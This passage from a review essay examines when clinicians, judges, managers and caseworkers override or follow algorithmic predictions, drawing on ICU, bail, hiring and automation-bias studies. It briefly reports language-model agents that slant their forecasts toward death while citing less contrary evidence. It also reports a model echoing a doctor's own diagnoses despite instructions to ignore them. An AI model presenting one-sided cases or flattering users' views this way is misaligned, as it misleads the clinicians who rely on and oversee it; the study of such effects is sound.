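The AI agents and clinicians all worked from the same records, so a misleading scan report could mislead all of them. Chance can also cause shared errors. Suppose 100 patients each have a true 30% risk of death. Survival is the best yes-or-no forecast for each patient, so an agent and three clinicians who all predict it will all be wrong about the roughly 30 who die. None of them has made a mistake that a reviewer could correct. Eight hours after a patient arrives, much of what determines survival to 90 days has not happened yet,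 so chance probably explains many of the shared errors.

After giving their own forecasts, the clinicians reviewed the agent's and judged them at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews. The agent's forecast was wrong in 99 of the reviews. Even if all 34 unfavourable reviews were among these, the clinicians found the agent's forecast defensible in at least 65 of the 99. Such a judgment can be reasonable, since a good forecast can turn out wrong. But a reviewer who overrides only forecasts that look unreasonable will leave most of the errors in place.

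The three reviewers could only reread the same chart, so a bedside clinician with new information might have corrected more of the errors.

### When a model already contains the doctor's judgment

Many models also use records of what doctors have already thought or done. The AKIpredictor's inputs include suspected sepsis and the doses of drugs that support the circulation. Decision2Care uses radiologists' reports on scans. Bao and colleagues note that its mortality forecasts may partly reflect early decisions to limit care, if the chart records them.

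Models can predict well from administrative data and the care team's activity alone. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models given only this information, with no blood results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record.

When a risk model uses doctors' test orders as inputs, a doctor who treats it as an independent second opinion can count her own judgment twice. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of sepsis, and something about his appearance leads his doctor to triple the odds, which raises her estimate to 25%. She orders a lactate test. Before the result arrives, the model doubles its odds because doctors usually order this test for patients they are worried about. If she treats that increase as new evidence and doubles her odds again, her estimate reaches 40%, although nobody has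 learned anything new about the patient.

The same input can be useful to someone else, such as a night doctor who has never met the patient and may not know that a colleague was worried, because the model's higher estimate reflects that worry.

Doctors' decisions can also form part of the outcome. The Bern definition of circulatory failure requires a high lactate level and either low blood pressure or drugs that support the circulation, so a doctor can make a patient with high lactate meet the definition by starting the drugs. The model by López Alcaraz and colleagues has an AUC of 0.97 for predicting whether a patient will be on an invasive ventilator within the next 24 hours. But more than half of its data came from patients who were on one during their stay, and its inputs include ventilator use and settings. Much of that accuracy may come from identifying patients already on a ventilator,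 who will probably still need it the next day.

A model that depends on doctors' actions may be least accurate before anyone has noticed a problem, which is when a warning would be most valuable. Yang and colleagues recommend testing models on the period before the first recorded sign that a clinician suspected a problem, such as an order for a relevant test. Deleting orders from the inputs does not fully remove this dependence, because a worried doctor may also have staff measure a patient's vital signs more often, and the number of readings then reflects her concern.

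### Language models as risk estimators

A general-purpose language model can estimate a patient's risk without training on the outcomes of past patients. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 435 intensive-care patients with brain haemorrhage, of whom 86 (20%) died in hospital. The researchers gave ChatGPT 18 facts about each patient and asked for a probability of death. They tried four prompts, some of which included examples of earlier patients or told the model to reason in steps. They compared ChatGPT with a conventional machine-learning model trained on 1,016 other patients at the same three hospitals.

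| Forecaster | AUC | Deaths forecast correctly | Survivors forecast correctly | All forecasts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.913 | 58% | 95% | 88% |
| ChatGPT, plain request | 0.874 | 97% | 56% | 64% |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 0.861 | 99% | 38% | 50% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning in steps | 0.868 | 90% | 65% | 70% |
| ChatGPT, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 90% | 67% | 72% |

In the last three columns, a risk of at least 50% counts as a forecast of death. ChatGPT ranked patients by risk fairly well with every prompt, but its probabilities were far too high. It forecast 237 deaths with the plain request and 301 with examples, but only 86 patients died. Forecasting survival for everyone would have been right for 80% of patients, more than ChatGPT got right with any prompt.

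Every example patient had died, which makes the effect of the examples less surprising. Changing the cutoff would remove much of the problem. The cutoff that best balanced the two kinds of error was between 74% and 88% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt, and 16% for the trained model. A hospital would therefore have to set a new cutoff each time it changed the prompt, and a doctor could not treat a figure such as 70% as the patient's actual risk.

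The trained model had an advantage because it learned from the same hospitals. The researchers used one version of ChatGPT, GPT-5.3 Instant, in March 2026, and submitted all 435 patients in a single batch for each prompt, so using other models or submitting patients one at a time might give different results. Calibration was also a problem in *Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit*, which compares language models with APACHE II. It finds the language models promising when they also have summaries of earlier hospital stays, but concludes that their calibration needs work. López Alcaraz and colleagues found that both language models and clinicians forecast less accurately than the study's trained model and improved when they received its output.

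### Language models that revise their own forecasts

*AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in which several language-model agents reviewed and updated forecasts of death. The researchers used two collections of ICU records, each with 1,607 cases, and compared the results with those of a simpler system in which the agents voted once.

The agents revised the forecast in 84% of cases in one dataset and 56% in the other. The average predicted risk rose by 8 and 5 percentage points, respectively, but the AUC did not clearly improve. Of the 761 revisions that changed the predicted outcome, 757 changed it from survival to death. Revising therefore had much the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold, and it took up to twice as long to run.

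The revised forecasts also included more supporting evidence than the simple-vote forecasts, but they mentioned contrary evidence less often, by 22 percentage points in one collection and 7 in the other. A doctor deciding whether to override would therefore see a stronger-looking case for a forecast that was no more accurate, and fewer of the facts that might lead her to question it.

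## Overrides recorded in practice: ICU discharge, hospital alerts, bail and hiring

In most of these comparisons, clinicians only wrote down a forecast. Field studies follow people who acted on their judgment by discharging a patient, ignoring an alarm, jailing a defendant or hiring an applicant. Their results are harder to interpret because each decision also determines which outcome researchers can observe.

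### Leaving intensive care in Cleveland

A patient who leaves intensive care too early may collapse on an ordinary ward, and one who stays too long takes up a bed that someone sicker may need. For *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 17,852 admissions to the medical ICUs of the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Every hour, the model estimates the probability of a safe discharge, meaning that the patient leaves and survives the next 72 hours without returning to intensive care.

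The researchers then compared the model with doctors' decisions in 509 admissions from April and May 2020. The doctors decided at 8:30 each morning who could leave. They agreed with the model in 84.5% of cases, counting each patient on each day as one case.

| | Doctors discharged the patient | Doctors kept the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Model rated the patient ready | 89 | 187 |
| Model rated the patient not ready | 120 | 1,590 |

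(These counts follow the text of the paper. Its own table has the 120 and the 187 the other way round.)

High agreement was easy to reach because, on most days, most ICU patients are not about to leave. Chance would have produced agreement in 79% of cases, and a model that never rated anyone ready for discharge would have matched the doctors in 89%. When the doctors discharged a patient, the model had rated that patient ready less than half the time.

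The doctors never saw the model's ratings, because Wu and colleagues ran it afterwards on stored records. The 307 mismatches are therefore disagreements and not overrides. A doctor who saw a "not ready" rating might have examined the patient again and changed her mind, so the study can't show how well doctors would override this model.

Patients who left although the model rated them not ready had 2.32 times the risk of death or readmission within 72 hours, compared with discharged patients it rated ready. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9. (The paper also gives the ratio as 2.23 in one place and as 7 in another, but 2.32 fits the interval best, because the estimate should lie near the square root of 1.1 × 4.9.)

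If 5% of the patients rated ready died or came back, the risk for the others would be about 12%, with an interval of 5.5% to 24.5%. That range runs from one extra bad outcome for every 200 such discharges, which would hardly justify changing the doctors' practice, to one for every five. The interval is this wide because only 30 patients in the 2020 group had a bad outcome within 72 hours.

Even a true ratio of 2.32 would show only that the model can identify riskier discharges, not that the doctors were wrong. At a risk of 12%, 88 of every 100 such patients come through safely, and their beds are free for others.

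Wu and colleagues also read the charts for the 307 disagreements. In 193 of them (63%) they judged the patient medically ready to leave, and most of these patients left later that day. In 61 the patient had a reason to stay, such as a planned procedure or a new fever. In 25 the model had missed something obvious, such as a patient still on dialysis. In the other 28 the doctors were being cautious, for example because they had removed a breathing tube within the past day. So in more than a quarter of the disagreements, the chart contained a fact that the model lacked or had got wrong. These percentages are rough, because the paper describes all 307 as patients whom the doctors kept but elsewhere counts only 187 such patients.

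With a cutoff of 90%, the model rated patients ready about five hours before doctors discharged them, and with a cutoff of 85%, nine hours before. But lowering a cutoff always produces earlier signals, and the probabilities were far too high. Only 21% of the ratings above 90% came true. Wu and colleagues call the Brier score of 0.254 good calibration, but giving every patient a 50% chance would have scored slightly better, at 0.25.

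### Outcomes that nobody observes

Nobody knows how the 187 patients the doctors kept would have fared if moved to a ward that morning. Economists call this a missing-data or selection problem, and it affects every study of real overrides.

| Decision | What becomes known | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge from the ICU | Whether a discharged patient dies or returns | Whether a patient who stayed could have left safely |
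| Response to a ward alert | What happens to a patient whom staff treat | Whether that patient would have recovered without treatment |
| Bail | Whether a released defendant commits a new offence | Whether a jailed defendant would have done so |
| Hiring | How long a new employee stays | How long a rejected applicant would have stayed |

Leaving out the unknown cases can completely hide a reviewer's skill. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, 20 of whom would offend if released. A judge jails 20 of the 100, including 12 who would have offended. Of the 80 she releases, 8 offend, a rate of 10%. A researcher who evaluates the algorithm using only the defendants it recommended releasing and the judge released will also get 10%, because these are the same 80 people. If all 100 had been released, as the algorithm recommended, the rate would have been 20%, so the judge halved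 it.

### Alerts on hospital wards

Clinicians often dismiss hospital alerts. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a systematic review in which override rates for drug alerts, which warn a doctor about a prescription, ranged from 46% to 96%. One common explanation is alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts without much thought after seeing too many unhelpful ones. Conventional ward scores, which warn that a patient is getting worse, also raise too many false alarms and still miss patients who are deteriorating, according to *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026).

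A high override rate is not in itself a sign of bad judgment, so hospitals sometimes audit what share of the overrides were appropriate. But that share can be high even when doctors miss most of the real dangers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drug alerts point to a real danger, and a tired doctor dismisses 900 alerts at random. On average, 855 of her 900 overrides (95%) will be appropriate, but she will have missed 45 of the 50 dangers. An audit therefore has to count missed dangers as well as justified overrides.

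Many overrides also have little to do with whether the algorithm was right. Singh and colleagues sort them by cause. A clinician may know something about the patient that the system doesn't, or may weigh the same facts differently. She may also agree with the advice but lack the time to act on it, have to follow a hospital rule that conflicts with it, or lack the skill to carry it out. For example, a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a certain heart drug may refer him to a cardiologist instead. If 35 of 50 clinicians override because they lack the skill, and the developers treat every override as a correction, the system will learn to stop giving good advice. Singh and colleagues have not yet published a test of their scheme, and the cause of an override is seldom recorded.

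*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) reports a hospital trial in which software raised an alert in 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions, and staff were free to ignore it. Staff reassessed or treated 48% of these patients within 24 hours. About 15 patients in this group (1.06%) went on to have a cardiac arrest, compared with about 31 of the rest (2.07%). After adjustment for other differences, the risk with a response was 0.54 times the risk without one (0.20 to 0.88).

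Ignoring the alerts may have led to deaths, but the comparison can't establish that, because staff chose which patients to see. They may have passed over patients who were already dying and had agreed to no further treatment. Timing also favours the group that got a response, because a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had reassessed him, counted as a patient without a response.

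Some hospitals no longer leave ward staff to decide whether an alert should bring the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse outside intensive care. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of alerts that called out the team automatically. Fewer inpatients died and the team went out more often. The finding is an association, so other changes in care may have contributed. If the alerts did reduce deaths, they may have done so by sending experienced staff to more bedsides, which could have helped even if ward nurses and doctors had been right to ignore earlier alerts. The team still used its own judgment about what to do on arrival.

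Randomised trials of sepsis alerts avoid the problem of staff choosing whom to treat. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which the alert also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. In a Thai trial that randomised groups of patients, the share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%. Both trials measure the effect of having alerts, including the ones that staff ignored, so neither can show whether ignoring a particular alert was a mistake.

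Hospitals can also randomise when alerts begin. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (2026) is the protocol for a trial with this design, known as a stepped wedge. Every group starts without alerts and switches to them at a randomly chosen time, so researchers can compare groups that have switched with groups still waiting.

Staff may also ignore alerts because nobody is free to respond. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate how many people a system should flag when some flags are ignored and capacity is limited. In their example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of seeking help without a flag and a 60% chance with one. Flagging the 40 at highest risk produces 30 requests on average. With capacity for 40 requests, it would be better to flag 60 people. With capacity for only 10,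 it would be better to flag 30, because people at lower risk would otherwise take some of the places. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, commonly used cutoffs lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit. A hospital where staff override many alerts may therefore need to change its cutoff or add staff, rather than press doctors to comply more often.

### Sixty-two bail judges and a risk score

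The most detailed evidence on who should override comes from courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk from the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

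A strict judge will see fewer offences than a lenient one because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many offences there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference then comes from which defendants the judge chose to release.

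The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, so we don't know whether those people would have missed court or been arrested again. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of these did one or the other. If all defendants had been released, the rate would have been between 13% (if none of the jailed defendants did either) and 30% (if all of them did). With assumptions this extreme, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

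Random assignment narrows this range. The court staffed its shifts by rotation, so defendants were assigned to judges almost at random, and judges on comparable shifts saw the same mix of people. Suppose three such judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of defendants, and 13%, 14% and 14.5% of those they release commit an offence. The offence rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so it would be about 15% for a judge who released everyone. This estimates the risk among all defendants, including those in jail. Angelova and colleagues fitted this kind of line for all defendants and for groups below various risk scores, which gave the algorithm's expected results at each release rate. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines for low scores did not have to extend far beyond the data.

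By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The estimated rate for all defendants was 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among those the judges released, which implies that the people they jailed were less risky on average than those they released. This last result is fragile because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would shift the estimated risk of the jailed group by about six points.

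The 10% share of judges who beat the algorithm is also an estimate, with a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. But luck does not seem to explain all the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, politics and legal training. The only difference in background was that former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The two imitations performed almost equally well, which showed that both groups used those facts in much the same way. The better judges did better than their imitation, so they must have drawn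 on useful private information. Because the other judges did worse than theirs, whatever else they considered must have made their decisions less accurate.

Several findings suggest how the weaker judges differed from the better ones. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with no telephone number or an address in another state, neither of which predicted much. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next, while the better judges hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race, but only 28 judges answered, so the result is only suggestive.

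Some overrides may reflect fear of blame more than a view about risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in offences. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared judges' decisions in cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because it shielded judges from some of the blame if a decision turned out badly.

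The 90% figure should not be applied to doctors. These judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearing lasted under five minutes, whereas an ICU doctor has examined the patient. The method might still work in intensive care, since many units also assign patients to whichever doctor is on duty. But it needs one clear outcome by which to judge everyone, and ICU discharge has several aims, including freeing beds.

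### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The companies paid for weeks of training and half of the employees left within 99 days, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%.

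The researchers counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and the better-rated one was not hired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose three applicants rated green and two with the lower rating, yellow, apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens would have made six, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average across all groups of applicants was 22%.

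Managers who made more exceptions made worse hires. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or about 10 percentage points, was associated with hires staying in the job for 6% to 7% less time, even among managers at the same site with similar applicants. These hires did not work noticeably faster either, so the managers do not seem to have been choosing more productive workers who would leave sooner.

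Nobody assigned managers or applicants at random, and the data do not include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the records show an exception even though the manager had chosen the green applicant first. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen.

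Hoffman and colleagues partly filled in the missing outcomes by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that chance could explain. When the manager had chosen a red, the passed-over greens stayed 14% longer and the passed-over yellows 12% longer. The clearest losses therefore came from hiring reds, the applicants with the lowest rating. The comparison covers only rejected applicants who were hired later, and they may differ from those who never were.

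In this study, managers who often overrode the test did worse than those who rarely did. Unlike the bail study, it does not estimate how many of its 445 managers beat the test, so the rare overrides may have been good ones. Among the judges, the number of overrides was no guide to their quality. A limit on overrides might have helped these companies, but it would have restrained the best judges as much as the worst.

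### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

People may be better at noticing when an algorithm is broken than at improving one that works. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a telephone hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. The highest-risk calls were labeled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one.

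A software fault then fed the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of the recorded values, so some workers saw wrong scores. The researchers later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the rest created an accidental experiment that an ethics board would not have approved if it had been planned.

| Calls | Share that workers chose to investigate |
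|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 shown, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 shown, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| All calls with a "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Calls with a "mandatory" label by mistake | 57% |

If the workers had followed only the displayed score, the first two rows would be equal. Instead, they investigated underrated families about twice as often as others with the same displayed score, and the results tended to support their judgment. More than half of the underrated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. There is no such outcome for families who weren't investigated, so the cases that workers missed can't be counted.

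Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They dropped 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels and about a third of all "mandatory" labels, so a mistake made an override only somewhat more likely. Dropping a correct label was not always an error, because workers also had to consider what the caller said and whether someone had recently investigated the family.

The workers could catch these errors because they heard the call and could open the county records that the fault had turned into zeros for the tool. But the study compares the workers' judgments with the score the tool should have shown, so it is evidence that they could notice a malfunction, not that they could outperform the tool when it worked.

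De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the workers' success. The workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, a skill that staff who start work with a score already on the screen may never acquire. The tool also showed only a number, without the facts behind it. If it had listed those facts, workers might have noticed the zeros at once, or they might have seen no need to open the records themselves.

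## What reviewers do when shown correct and faulty AI output

Clinicians looking at a model's output often have only the chart that the model used, whereas the hotline workers in Allegheny County could check a score against other sources. Experiments can test whether clinicians can still tell good output from bad. The researchers choose the cases, so they know the right answers, and they can insert errors that would be unethical in real care.

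### A biased model for respiratory failure

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease (COPD) was the cause. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, blood results and a chest X-ray.

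Clinicians rated two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations marking what the model had relied on in the X-ray.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
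| Sound model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Without explanations, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the sound model raised it. If clinicians in a hospital reacted the same way, AI would lower their accuracy overall once more than about a fifth of its predictions were as bad as the biased model's (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)).

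Much of this imbalance would arise even if clinicians trusted both models equally. They were already right 73% of the time, so good advice could correct only the other 27% of their answers, while bad advice could make any of the 73% wrong. If they had switched to the model's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, the harm would have been 2.7 times the benefit (73 divided by 27). The actual ratio was 3.9 without explanations and 2.1 with them. This comparison is rough because it treats the sound model as always right and the biased one as always wrong, but the results are consistent with clinicians barely being able to tell the two apart.

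The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true benefit could be modest or zero. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have made the bias easy to spot.

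### Automation bias, undue distrust and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite failure is undue distrust, rejecting output that should be followed. A reviewer can be prone to both. They are easiest to measure when reviewers answer before seeing the AI's answer and can then change their own.

| Her first answer | The AI's answer | If she switches | If she keeps her answer |
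|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | She corrects an error | Undue distrust |
| Right | Wrong | Automation bias | She overrides correctly |

The labels describe rates better than single cases, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. A doctor who switches in 60% of the cases in each row seems neither gullible nor stubborn, but she could do as well by switching at random. A doctor who switches in 80% of the cases in the first row and 20% in the second is telling good advice from bad. A hospital that records only how often its doctors accept the AI's advice can't distinguish between these two doctors.

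If doctors don't give their own answers before seeing the AI's suggestions, researchers need another way to find out which mistakes the doctors would have made unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in a randomly chosen subset of consultations.

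When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it. Seeing the suggestion therefore seems to account for 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, less than a third, and even that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The assistant also helped doctors, raising the share of consultations in which their top three diagnoses included the right one from 62% to 75%. These results call for some caution because the research team included the company that makes the assistant.

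Anchoring happens when a person's estimate stays too close to the first number she sees, even if she doesn't accept that number. Suppose the doctor puts the risk for the man with pneumonia at 60%, sees the score's 20%, and moves to 50%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the score, giving it a weight of 25%. That weight alone isn't evidence of bias, because she should move somewhat if the score adds information. A better test is to change whether she sees the score before or after making her own estimate. If she reaches 50% when she estimates first but 35% when she sees the score first, the order caused the 15-point gap, since the evidence is the same.

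### Trials with language models

In early trials with language models, doctors gained too little from a good model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to a language model and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score among the 50 doctors was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors with access gained about an eighth of what they would have gained by copying the model's answers. They may have distrusted the model unduly, but some may not have known how to prompt it well.

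*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors follow faulty AI advice. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

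Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set that included errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six recommendations had errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points, unless the errors also affected how doctors handled the other three. Every doctor in the trial had been trained and had access to AI, so the result can't show whether training reduced the damage, or whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have with none.

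Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its answers with the doctor's and comment on the differences. They had 27 of the 70 American doctors see the model's analysis before giving their own answers, and the other 43 answer first.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
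| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the model's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues suggest that advice is more persuasive before a doctor has made up her mind. Anchoring on a model that scores 87% will usually help, but seeing a faulty model's analysis first would presumably do more harm.

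When doctors answered first and then saw the model's analysis, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so about 81% of the changes were improvements. This is weak evidence that the doctors could recognise good advice, because a doctor who accepted an accurate model's suggestions at random would also improve more often than get worse.

The model's answers also shifted towards the doctors'. In a sample of 58 cases, the model listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it was given her answers, and in 3% where it was given only the case. Its instructions were to disregard her answers in its own analysis. A doctor who gives a language model her opinion before asking for a second one may therefore get part of her own view back and take it as confirmation. The 3% figure also suggests that doctors who saw the model's list first did not simply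 copy it.

### Experience and faulty advice

Experience seems to protect people from bad advice more than it helps them use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made them up, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

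| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

With right suggestions, the three groups of readers were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its staff only with a well-functioning model would have seen no reason to prefer the experienced readers. When the suggestions were wrong, even the best group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. This drop is measured from accuracy with right suggestions. If those suggestions raised accuracy, the drop from unaided reading would be smaller.

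Less experienced doctors can also gain the most from AI output. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. The less experienced doctors gained much less when the lists were biased.

Doctors may be more careful with real patients than with invented cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics where researchers used a classifier to try to identify which notes came from doctors who had received a chatbot's help. The classifier did little better than chance, which the researchers take as strong evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or if its assessments resembled their own, and such a test would not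 detect a few wrongly accepted diagnoses.

### Four ICU clinicians and 20 cases

Most of these trials concern diagnosis, but López Alcaraz and colleagues tested forecasts in intensive care. They used the same model of patient deterioration that they had compared with clinicians for accuracy. Four clinicians studied records for 20 cases and answered yes or no on four outcomes. They then saw the model's probabilities for the same cases and could revise their answers.

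The researchers measured the change with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts. A clinician who identifies 70% of the deaths and 80% of the survivors has an index of 0.5. For yes-or-no forecasts, the index equals twice the AUC minus one.

| Outcome | Average index, clinicians alone | Average index, with the model |
|---|---|---|
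| Death in hospital | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Drugs to support the circulation | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Invasive ventilation | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Kidney dysfunction | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.45 |

López Alcaraz and colleagues report an average increase of 12%, meaning 0.12 on the index's scale. This is about 36% of the starting value of 0.33 and corresponds to a rise in AUC from 0.67 to 0.73.

All of these figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 cases. The published indices imply that only seven of the 20 ended in death, so correctly predicting one more death raises a clinician's index by 0.14, which is more than the average improvement. Each clinician's index for death could easily be wrong by 0.4 in either direction. Across the 16 combinations of clinician and outcome, the index rose in 12, stayed the same in two and fell in two. In one of the two falls, the clinician who had been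 best at forecasting the use of circulatory drugs went from 0.89 to 0.78, a difference of one case.

Some of the improvement may have come from rereading, because the clinicians were looking at the same records a second time and no comparison group did so without the model. The researchers also planted no errors, so the test can't show how the clinicians would have handled a faulty probability.

### Oncologists and a prognostic index

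A larger study of forecasts has a problem with its standard of accuracy. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 American oncologists to estimate life expectancy for three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists then saw an estimate attributed to a machine-learning algorithm and answered again. The share of accurate estimates rose by 20.9 percentage points from 54.9%.

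The patients were invented, so the researchers could not compare the estimates with actual survival. Instead, they counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of a figure from another prognostic index, which they had adjusted after talking to lung cancer specialists. The supposed algorithm's estimate was a range centred on that same figure. For one patient, the index gave 21 months, so any answer from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, and the algorithm's estimate was 18 to 24 months. An oncologist who repeated any number in the algorithm's range was therefore certain to be counted as accurate.

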